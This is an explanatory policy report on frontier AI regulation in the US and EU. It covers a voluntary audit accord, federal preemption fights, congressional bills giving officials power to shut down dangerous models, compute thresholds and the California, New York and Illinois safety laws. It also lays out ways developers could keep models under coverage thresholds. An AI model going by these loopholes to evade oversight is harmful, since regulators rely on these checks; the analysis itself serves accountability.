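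The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord as saying that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". A signatory that never hired an auditor would have broken its word, and since December there has been a date by which to judge that. However, the accord gives no standard for judging whether the auditor did the job adequately.

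The law requires CFIUS agreements to be effective, verifiable, and capable of being monitored and enforced. The accord fails that test on enforcement and mostly fails it on verification. An auditor could verify a great deal, but the company chooses and pays the auditor and can keep the report private, so the public might learn only that the company says it passed. The critic also objects that the accord does nothing to change the companies' commercial incentives to keep advancing capabilities.

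The Cato Institute argues for the accord partly because companies could adapt their controls as the technology changes and choose specialist auditors without government licensing. Audits might find a flaw in a company's procedures before it does any harm. If harm occurred, the records could help a court decide whether the company was reckless or had an unforeseeable accident. Cato also notes that the FTC might be able to punish a company that breaks a public promise, which would be easier if the promise were more precise.

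The accord could also influence the law indirectly. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, says that voluntary commitments can shape expectations of reasonable conduct over time, even for companies that didn't sign. The accord itself says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Congress could take the four layers, add rules on auditors' independence and require companies to report the results, and the signatories would find it awkward to object to the basic structure.

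Cato objects that a new lab that never signed the accord would have no obligations under it, and that smaller companies had no say in a standard that may eventually govern them. It also complains that the accord sets no limits on the government, so officials could decide for themselves that a company's controls weren't robust and retaliate with export controls. Cato says the government has already used export controls against Anthropic's models.

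The accord's main strength is probably its timing. If the companies keep to the December dates, outside auditors will be examining all six about a year before Illinois's mandatory audits begin. The Biden administration's 2023 voluntary commitments didn't include an outside audit of whether a company's controls work.

The administration may go further. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to submit recommendations, so they are due around the start of February 2027. Clayton said the group was considering mandatory incident reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The group is also looking at how existing liability law might apply to AI companies, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

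### Federal pressure on the states

The administration has asked companies to act voluntarily while trying to stop states from requiring them to act. Congress can override, or "preempt", state laws within its constitutional powers, but a president can't cancel a state statute by executive order.

Congress has so far declined to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill. Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some of the funding from BEAD, a federal broadband programme, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

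The order has not stopped the main state laws. California's took effect three weeks later, and New York and Illinois went ahead with theirs. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 although the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, had asked him to veto it.

Utah is the clearest case in which federal pressure appears to have worked. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, had proposed a bill much like California's. It would have required public safety plans from developers earning at least $500 million a year and set a 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband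 Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia plans to bring it back. The letter was ordinary political lobbying and didn't depend on the December order, so it is better evidence of the White House's influence on a Republican legislature than of the order's legal force.

The industry's main argument for preemption is that fifty sets of rules would be expensive and sometimes contradictory. Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, told a Washington panel on 1 December that the burden would fall most heavily on smaller businesses. This argument is stronger against state AI laws in general than against frontier safety laws, whose heaviest duties fall on large developers. CCIA's chief economist estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but the figure depends on the association's assumptions about productivity and how quickly businesses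 adopt AI.

### Bills in Congress

The most developed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. It would require developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations to report incidents, undergo independent audits and keep assessing the safety of their models. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding "an imminent catastrophic risk". The frontier laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed give no regulator a comparable power.

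Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes several other proposals. The table compares the FRONTIER Act with three that would also let the government stop a model.

| Proposal | Duties or penalties | How it would stop a model | Stage in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Incident reports, independent audits, continuing safety assessments | Emergency order from the Commerce Secretary | In the House; Trahan is rewriting it |
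| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | No release of superintelligence, which the bill defines by several dangerous abilities | Pause on advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists | Introduced in both houses in September |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Keep the technical ability to shut a system down | Shutdown order from the Homeland Security Secretary after certain catastrophic incidents | Ted Lieu, a House Democrat, plans to push for it |
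| Human Control Over AI Act | Criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable safeguards | Ban on models that can improve themselves recursively, until federal safeguards exist | Ro Khanna, a House Democrat, plans to introduce it |

Preemption has been the hardest part of the FRONTIER Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a draft Obernolte and Trahan released in June would have overridden state laws for three years. That month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against a three-year freeze. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said at the December panel, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). The bill as introduced would still bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency,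 audits and incident reporting, which are the core of the state frontier laws.

On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a new version in which the federal rules would be a minimum, so state laws that protect people better would survive. The new version would also require disclosures and audits when a company uses AI systems to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A federal minimum would help most in states that have no frontier law, but it would give the industry much less of what it wants, because companies would still have to follow the strictest state's law.

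The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Trump could still veto their bills. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so if everyone voted, Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. At the December panel, Fiefia said he wasn't confident of a comprehensive law within twelve months. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center and favours strong federal rules, didn't expect one within a year either.

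## Which models and companies do the US and EU rules cover?

The US has no federal statute on frontier AI in force and is unlikely to have one soon, so developers' binding safety duties come mainly from California, New York, Illinois and the European Union. All four use training compute to identify the most capable models, but the EU's threshold is ten times lower than the states'. The state laws also cover models that a company keeps for its own use, which EU law mostly does not cover.

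| | California, New York and Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Type of model | Foundation model | General-purpose AI model |
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^23 suggests a general-purpose model; more than 10^25 creates a presumption of systemic risk |
| Company size | Heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | No revenue test |
| Can officials add a model below the threshold? | No | Yes, the Commission can designate it |
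| Can a company contest coverage above the threshold? | Only by disputing the facts | Yes, by showing that the model is an exception |
| Open-source models | No exemption | Partial exemption, but none for models with systemic risk |
| Unreleased models | Covered | Mostly outside the rules |

### The three state laws

The states' 10^26 total includes later fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) and reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good outputs), so a model can start below the threshold and cross it months later.

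The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and has used or "intends to use" enough compute to pass the threshold. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same wording, but the Illinois General Assembly left out the words about intention. A company that is a tenth of the way through a training run planned to pass the threshold is already a frontier developer in California and New York, but in Illinois it could argue that it hasn't yet used enough compute.

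New York's law originally covered a model only if it also cost more than $100 million in compute to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The law also defined large developers by their compute, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul complained that the bill put broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine, and the amended version adopted California's definitions.

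The $500 million threshold applies to gross revenue in the previous calendar year, including the revenue of affiliates, meaning any company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same owner. A small lab inside a big corporation therefore counts as large. Investors' money isn't revenue, so a start-up that had raised and spent billions of dollars on training but sold very little would avoid the heavier duties. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a company whose revenue jumped from $100 million in 2026 to $5 billion in 2027 wouldn't become a large developer until January 2028.

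| Every frontier developer must | Only large frontier developers must |
|---|---|
| Publish a basic transparency report with each new model | Add summaries of risk assessments to that report |
| Report critical safety incidents | Write, publish and follow a safety framework (from 2028 in Illinois) |
| Avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Send the state summaries of any assessments of risks from internal use |
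| Not retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers (California and Illinois) | Give those staff an anonymous internal channel (California and Illinois) |
| | File a disclosure statement (New York and Illinois) |
| | Hire an independent auditor every year (Illinois, from 2028) |

California's act doesn't specify where a developer must be based. New York's applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". According to a law firm's comparison on Mondaq, all three laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state, which would include effectively every major frontier developer in the world.

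That reading works well for released models, but New York's clause could leave a gap for unreleased ones. If a company trained a model in California and used it only there, the model would not be developed, deployed or operating in New York. That would change if staff in a New York office started using it.

New York also exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research on AI, along with Empire AI, a research consortium. New York and Illinois define the "persons" they regulate as individuals, companies and other nongovernmental organisations, so a government laboratory that trained its own frontier model would apparently have no obligations under either law.

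### The EU's two categories

The EU's broad category is the general-purpose AI model, one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that developers can build into many different products. The AI Act's definition sets no numerical threshold, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) suggest counting a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data.

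Many models pass this test. When the guidelines came out, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, had identified at least 201 models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that may have been, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

The test is only indicative, and the legal definition prevails where the two conflict. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech falls outside the category because its abilities are too narrow. An unusually versatile model would qualify even if it were trained with less than 10^23 FLOP. The guidelines don't bind companies, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

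Most of the safety duties apply only to a narrower category, general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. This category covers models with "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. *Article 51* of the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. The definition becomes more demanding as the best models improve, but the compute threshold stays the same until the Commission changes it.

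A provider can try to rebut the presumption, but it must prove that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The most promising argument is probably that the model lags behind the leading ones. The European Commission asks for benchmark results, or forecasts if training isn't finished. The provider can't rely on its safeguards, because the Commission treats a dangerous model with good safeguards as a model with systemic risk. The duties apply unless and until the Commission accepts the provider's argument.

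The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP that has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons for one.

The state laws have no such procedures. Unless the legislature changes the law, the threshold of 10^26 operations determines whether a model is a frontier model, regardless of how capable or dangerous the model is.

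### Calculating whether a model is covered

Anyone who knows a language model's size and the amount of data its developer used can estimate its training compute with a simple approximation:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. Processing one token takes about two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more for each parameter.

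Suppose that a developer trains a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is almost four times the EU threshold but only 38% of the one in the three American state laws, so the EU presumes systemic risk while the state laws don't apply. Reinforcement learning could bring the model under the state laws if it used another 6.2 × 10^25 operations. If each token of reinforcement learning took eight operations per parameter (two to generate the token and six to learn from it), that would be about 19 trillion tokens, more than the developer used in the original run.

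Many developers now build mixture-of-experts models, which contain many subnetworks but use only a few of them for each token. Only the active parameters go into the formula. Training a model with 49 billion active parameters takes about 2.9 × 10^11 operations per token, far fewer per token than the first model.

| Model | Training tokens needed to reach 10^25 (EU) | Training tokens needed to reach 10^26 (US states) |
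|---|---|---|
| 405 billion parameters, all active | 4.1 trillion | 41 trillion |
| 49 billion active parameters | 34 trillion | 340 trillion |

The second model's developer would need to train it on about 22 times as much text as the first developer used before the state laws covered it. The model might have far more than 49 billion parameters in total, but the inactive ones add almost nothing to the compute count. A developer can therefore build a very large model this way without coming close to the American threshold.

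### Modified and open-source models

In the EU, a company that modifies another developer's model generally becomes the model's provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 405-billion-parameter model, a third would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, or enough to train it on another 5.2 trillion tokens. If the company can't know or estimate the original compute, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 FLOP, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

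A company that modifies an ordinary general-purpose model has to document only its own changes. But a company that makes a large enough modification to a model with systemic risk takes on all the systemic-risk duties, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

Very few modifications reach the one-third mark. DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) notes that fine-tuning far below it can still change what a model can do. Removing a model's trained refusals, for example, takes very little compute. The rule protects thousands of small businesses from duties they couldn't meet, but it also lets a company make a model much more dangerous without becoming its provider.

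The state laws have no one-third rule. They count any later training that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", and don't specify what happens when the preceding model came from another company. In California and New York, a company that lightly fine-tuned someone else's frontier model would probably not become a frontier developer, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, the necessary compute. This is less certain under Illinois's wording.

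Open-source providers get some relief in the EU. They don't have to supply technical documentation to the AI Office or to companies that build on their models, provided that they

- use a free and open licence;
- publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use;
- don't make money from the model.

Under the last condition, even charging for technical support, training or maintenance counts as making money, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*. The exemption also doesn't cover models with systemic risk, so the developer of the 405-billion-parameter model couldn't use it. In the American states, publishing a frontier model's weights counts as deploying it, and the developer has the same duties as for a closed model.

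### When coverage begins

In the three states, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts to train a large enough model, even if it never releases the model. Incident reporting also applies to unreleased models, and a large developer's framework must cover the risks of using its models internally. Only the transparency report isn't due until deployment, which means making the model available to a third party. Giving outside evaluators access doesn't count as deployment, so a company can have a model tested for months before publishing the report.

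A frontier developer can be someone who has only begun training, but a frontier model is defined as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. If a half-trained model caused an incident, its developer might argue that it wasn't yet a frontier model and that there was nothing to report. The legislators probably didn't intend to allow this argument, since they deliberately included developers who have only just started training.

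The EU's rules depend instead on whether a model is placed on the EU market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that the Act's definition excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time as part of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free. Downloads and online access both count. The rules cover providers based anywhere, but those outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it.

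Some duties start while a model intended for the European market is still in development. The European Commission treats a model's life as beginning with its main training run and expects the provider to assess systemic risks from then on. This approach is sensible, but it fits awkwardly with a definition that excludes models still in development. If a company decided never to offer the model in Europe, it's hard to see how the Commission could hold the company to those early duties.

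As a partial exception, the law treats an unreleased model as being on the market if a company builds it into a product and sells that product, according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, which criticizes the guidelines for not explaining how far this goes. An unreleased model that powers a chatbot the company sells would clearly qualify. One that only generated training data for a public model probably wouldn't, although the compute used to generate that data counts towards the public model's total, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

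If a large developer trains a model with more than 10^26 operations and uses it only for its own AI research, California's law applies to the model, but EU law largely doesn't. If another company sells a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, EU law covers it, but California's doesn't.

In the EU, providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

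### Who does the counting

Under both US and EU rules, the developer makes the first calculation of a model's training compute, but only the EU requires it to send regulators the result. The Commission expects a provider to estimate the total before the main training run begins, since the company must plan and reserve computing resources by then. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, *Article 52* of the Act requires the provider to notify the Commission without delay and within two weeks at most. If the estimate is lower, the provider must keep monitoring the total for as long as it develops the model.

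The notification gives the compute to two significant figures and explains how the provider estimated it. The provider can, for example, track how many chips it used, for how long and how intensively, or calculate the operations from the model's design, as in the examples above. Any method is allowed if it stays within a 30% margin of error, according to Mayer Brown (2025). This margin makes no difference to a model at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, but close to the threshold it could affect whether the provider has to notify. A provider whose model actually took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP could honestly estimate 9 × 10^24 and conclude that it had nothing to report.

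If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model on its own initiative and impose a fine. To do so, it first has to find out that the model exists and roughly how much compute went into it. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade secret protection, so outsiders should be able to see which models it has classified.

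The American states require less disclosure. None of them requires a developer to tell anyone that a model has crossed 10^26 operations. Transparency reports don't have to include training compute either, so readers of a complete report may not be able to tell whether the law required it.

New York and Illinois partly fill this gap by requiring disclosure statements. From January 2027, a large frontier developer that operates in either state without filing one risks a penalty of $1,000 a day, and each state will publish a list of the companies that have filed. The statements identify the company, its owners and its contacts, but the statutes don't require a list of its models or their compute. A company that wrongly concludes it is below the threshold won't be on the list. California has no equivalent register.

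Revenue is easier to check than a training run. Listed companies publish audited accounts, and a private company's revenue is usually known to its investors and the tax authorities. Hardly anyone outside a developer, except perhaps its cloud provider, has comparable evidence about its training runs.

### Is compute a good proxy for risk?

The European Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for a model's generality and capabilities, but still considers it the most suitable measure for now. Compute combines the size of a model and the amount of training data in one number, which a company can estimate fairly easily. A developer can also calculate it before training starts, but can't test a model's abilities until at least part of the training is done.

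A high threshold also keeps small companies outside the rules. The California Legislature wanted to track the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Only a handful of models exceeded 10^26 operations when Illinois's governor signed the state's act in July 2026, according to the comparison on Mondaq, but analysts projected about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

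A fixed threshold would cover too many models if the best models of 2030 use far more compute than today's. Many of the projected 200 would be unremarkable by then, but their developers would still have to write reports about catastrophic risk.

A compute threshold could also cover too few models, because developers keep getting the same capabilities from less compute. Suppose the compute needed for a given level of ability halved every year. A developer could then match a model that takes 10^26 operations today with only 1.25 × 10^25 three years later. The new model would be as dangerous as the old one, but the state laws wouldn't apply to it. The EU's threshold would still cover it, but a few months later developers could build an equally capable model below that threshold too.

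Both the states and the EU include reinforcement learning in the training compute total, so developers can't use it to evade the threshold. But the same amount of compute can improve a model much more in one kind of training than in another, so two models with identical totals may have very different abilities. Developers can also improve results after training, without adding to the total, by letting a model work longer on each problem or giving it better tools. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) acknowledged that some models below the threshold might pose systemic risks because of their reach, scalability, or "scaffolding", the software that helps a model use tools and carry out long tasks.

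Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, could keep a capable model under a compute threshold if only the small model's own training counted. The EU guidelines count the original model's compute toward the distilled model's total, according to DLA Piper. The state laws don't mention distillation, so a developer could argue that a small model it had trained from scratch on a frontier model's outputs was a new model with a low compute total.

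These weaknesses matter more for the state laws than for the EU. The Commission can use 10^25 as a first filter, then add dangerous models below it and remove weak ones above it. This flexibility depends on the Commission having enough information and being willing to use its powers, and it makes coverage less predictable for companies. The states rely on the threshold alone, which will fit the frontier less well each year unless someone updates it.

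Lawmakers and officials have tried or considered several alternatives, which all have problems of their own:

- **Training cost.** New York's original $100 million test would have left out cheaply trained models, but costs fall as chips improve, and a company has some freedom in how it accounts for them.
- **Benchmarks.** The AI Act lets the Commission add capability tests to the compute threshold. These measure something closer to the actual risk, but they come late in development, and a developer that wanted to avoid regulation could make little effort to get a good score.
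- **Government testing.** The voluntary federal scheme relies on classified cyber tests, which are harder to prepare for, but companies and the public can't see where the threshold is.
- **Company size.** The states already use revenue to decide who bears the heavier duties. Regulating large developers as companies, whatever compute each model used, would avoid disputes over individual training runs but might miss a well-funded newcomer with few sales.

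The best option is probably to use compute as an early warning and capability tests to correct it. The EU's rules already allow this, but California would have to change its statute.

California's Department of Technology must make its first recommendations on the definitions by 1 January 2027. It has to consider outside verification, how simple the test is, and whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply. These aims conflict because the simplest number to calculate in advance is one that only the developer can see. Ziosi and her co-authors list the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. The department can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to pass.

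## What do the US state laws require?

The laws in California, New York and Illinois mostly require disclosure. A developer must publish certain documents, send certain reports and avoid misleading people. The laws contain few rules about how a company builds, tests or uses its models. None requires a model to pass a safety test before release or sets a maximum level of risk.

California's SB 53 contains no general duty to take care. The legislature seems to have known how much this left out, since it wrote in the act's opening findings that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

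### California's duties, one by one

The duty to publish a safety framework and follow it comes closest to regulating how a company treats its models. The statute lists ten topics the framework must cover but leaves the content almost entirely to the developer, which only has to describe how it "approaches" each one. On the use of outside evaluators, for instance, a company could arguably comply by writing that it rarely uses any. The developer must review the framework at least once a year but only has to update it "as appropriate".

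Suppose a developer's framework says that two outside teams will test its safeguards against biological misuse before any release. If the developer releases a model after only one team has tested them, the Attorney General can sue, even though nothing else in SB 53 requires outside testing. If the framework had said only that the company considers outside testing where appropriate, the same release would not have broken any rule.

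When a developer materially changes its framework, the act requires it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of the change. The act doesn't define "material" or set a standard for the justification, so a poor one would apparently comply. A company might also work under its new rules for almost a month before anyone outside could read them. The act doesn't specify which version binds the company in the meantime, though a court might well choose the published one.

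The law requires every frontier developer's transparency report to include seven basic items, such as the release date and the intended uses. These are easy to check but reveal little about safety. Large developers must also include risk summaries, which are more useful, but their content depends on the company's own framework. The developer summarises the assessments it conducted "pursuant to" that framework, so the report doesn't have to cover a test the framework doesn't call for. The developer also has some control over how often it reports, because a "substantially modified" version of an old model needs a new report, and each company explains in its framework how it decides when a modification is substantial enough.

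Developers can redact both kinds of document where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. No official reviews the redactions before publication, but the five-year rule preserves the evidence for a later investigation.

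Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must do this every three months, unless they specify "another reasonable schedule". The summaries only cover assessments that the developer chose to carry out or promised in its framework. They are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law, and outsiders have hardly any other way to learn about models that a company hasn't released.

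The incident-reporting rule gives the company much less discretion. It specifies which events must be reported, the 15-day deadline, who receives the report, and what the form must contain: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

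SB 53 also prohibits every frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and prohibits large developers from making them about how well they follow their frameworks. The ban extends beyond the documents that the law requires, so a chief executive's claim in an interview could violate it unless the claim was reasonable and made in good faith.

SB 53's whistleblower rules impose specific duties of conduct. A frontier developer may not punish safety staff for reporting serious dangers or violations to the Attorney General, federal authorities or their own managers, or use contracts to prevent such reports. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. They don't have to share a report with an officer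 or director accused in it.

If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have taken the same action anyway. These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer without that responsibility has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The rules are important in a system built on self-reporting because they give the state a source of information other than the company's management.

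California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows the limits of this approach. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses the company of failing to secure and monitor its tests. But SB 53 has no rule on how securely a developer must contain a model during testing, so a state that objects to the testing itself has to find a broken promise in the company's framework or use more general law. General law may also offer stronger remedies. According to the Associated Press, Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Under SB 53, a developer that breaches its framework faces only a civil penalty.

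### SB 1047 and the narrower law that followed

California came close to passing a law with much stronger duties of conduct. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, by Scott Wiener, the state senator who later wrote SB 53. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) describes it as a high-profile bill that would have imposed safety and testing obligations on developers of large-scale models. The final text of SB 1047 would have required developers to

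- build in a way to shut a model down completely, before starting to train it;
- take reasonable care to prevent the model from causing or enabling "critical harm", such as mass casualties;
- hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm;
- hire an independent auditor every year from 2026.

The duty to hold back dangerous models would have made the biggest difference, because a court could have found a model too dangerous to release even if the developer had followed its own policy. Under SB 53, a court can only consider whether the company followed its policy, filed its reports and told the truth. One objection is that nobody had established what level of risk from an AI model is unreasonable, so a developer might not have learned the answer until it was sued. Courts apply similar standards to other dangerous products, but usually with much more experience of how those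 products fail.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he stressed getting the rules right and objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous. He also asked a working group of experts to study the subject. The objection about model size can't have been decisive, because exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which also covers only very large models. The two bills differ more in what they require developers to do.

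The working group published its final report in June 2025, and Wiener's new bill, SB 53, was meant to put its recommendations into law. California Assembly staff called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and said it took a "very light-touch" approach that relied on transparency to ensure safety. The bill required relatively little of the major developers, most of which already published frameworks. Legislators removed its audit requirement after opposition.

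Wiener wanted the bill to "advance an industrial policy for AI" as well as improve safety, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The act accordingly includes plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster, though that part takes effect only if the state funds it. Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

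### What New York changed

New York's legislature also began with a stronger bill. The RAISE Act, as first passed in 2025, would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have let the Attorney General read each company's unredacted safety protocol, as MultiState notes. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026. They repealed the original text and replaced it with something very close to California's law. California also considered a ban on unreasonably dangerous releases, and neither state now has one.

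Morrison Foerster describes the frameworks and transparency reports that California and New York require as identical, but the wording differs slightly. The New York State Senate's text requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while California requires it to describe how the developer "approaches" each topic. New York's wording might make it harder to comply with a vague framework, but no court has interpreted it yet.

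The more important difference is who supervises. New York is setting up an office inside its Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, and the large developers will pay the office's costs. The office can write rules to implement the act and consider extra disclosures, such as more information after an incident or copies of companies' frameworks. New York's disclosure duties could therefore grow without another legislative vote, while California's emergency office has no comparable power.

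New York also requires large developers to register by filing a disclosure statement, which they must renew at least every two years. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it or has done so in the previous five years. For a publicly traded company, the threshold is 50%.

New York's RAISE Act requires incident reports within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The clock starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a company can't delay the deadline by prolonging its investigation. Developers need the office's agreement to send their internal-use summaries on a schedule other than every three months. Unlike California's law, the RAISE Act has no whistleblower rules of its own.

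### What Illinois added

SB 315 passed the Illinois House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Illinois Clears Landmark AI Safety Bill* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. The act combines California's whistleblower protections, except its rule on the burden of proof, with New York's registration requirement and 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Developers must register annually and report incidents to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General.

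The Illinois act's main addition is an annual independent audit for large developers. The audit covers the section of the act on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and false statements. Incident reporting is in a different section, so the auditor has no express duty to check whether a company reported every incident. A smaller addition requires large developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, to make their claims easier to verify.

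The audit was the most disputed part of the bill. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that Illinois would require private companies to make "highly subjective" judgments, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The objection is reasonable because SB 315 has no detailed standard for an adequate framework, so two competent auditors could disagree about the same company.

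The audit requirement applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which can afford lawyers. This weakens an objection from Jeremy Kudon, who leads a coalition of start-ups. In Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026), he called audits an "expensive requirement" for companies with few or no lawyers. Jon Iwry, a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton Accountable AI Lab, thought many of the requirements were still modest given the scale of the technology.

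### Which Illinois duties start in 2027

Law firms disagree about when the Illinois act's duties begin. The table in the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* lists 2028 as the start date for transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblower protections. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* says that "many" substantive obligations begin that year. Wilson Sonsini says that most duties begin on 1 January 2027 and only the framework and audit provisions begin in 2028.

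The Illinois statute supports Wilson Sonsini's reading. It sets a date of 1 January 2028 for only two duties, the framework and the audit, and 1 January 2027 for the disclosure statement. The other duties have no specified dates, so they begin when the act takes effect. The act has no effective-date clause, and under Illinois's general rule, a bill that passes before 1 June without one takes effect on the following 1 January. SB 315 cleared the legislature on 27 May 2026, so it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

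The 2028 date for the framework duty does not apply to transparency reports, although both are in the same section. The audit provision, later in that section, repeats the date, which would be unnecessary if the first mention covered the whole section. Incident reports and whistleblower protections are in other sections.

During 2027, large developers must publish summaries of the assessments they conducted under a framework that Illinois doesn't yet require. Those that comply with California's law will already have such a framework.

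### The three laws side by side

All the start dates in this table are 1 January. The duties marked "every frontier developer" apply to all frontier developers, and the rest apply only to large ones.

| Duty | Who owes it | Start date | Recipient | Public or confidential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large developers | California 2026; New York 2027; Illinois 2028 | The public | Public, with redactions |
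| Publish and justify material changes within 30 days | Large developers | California 2026; New York 2027; Illinois 2028 | The public | Public, with redactions |
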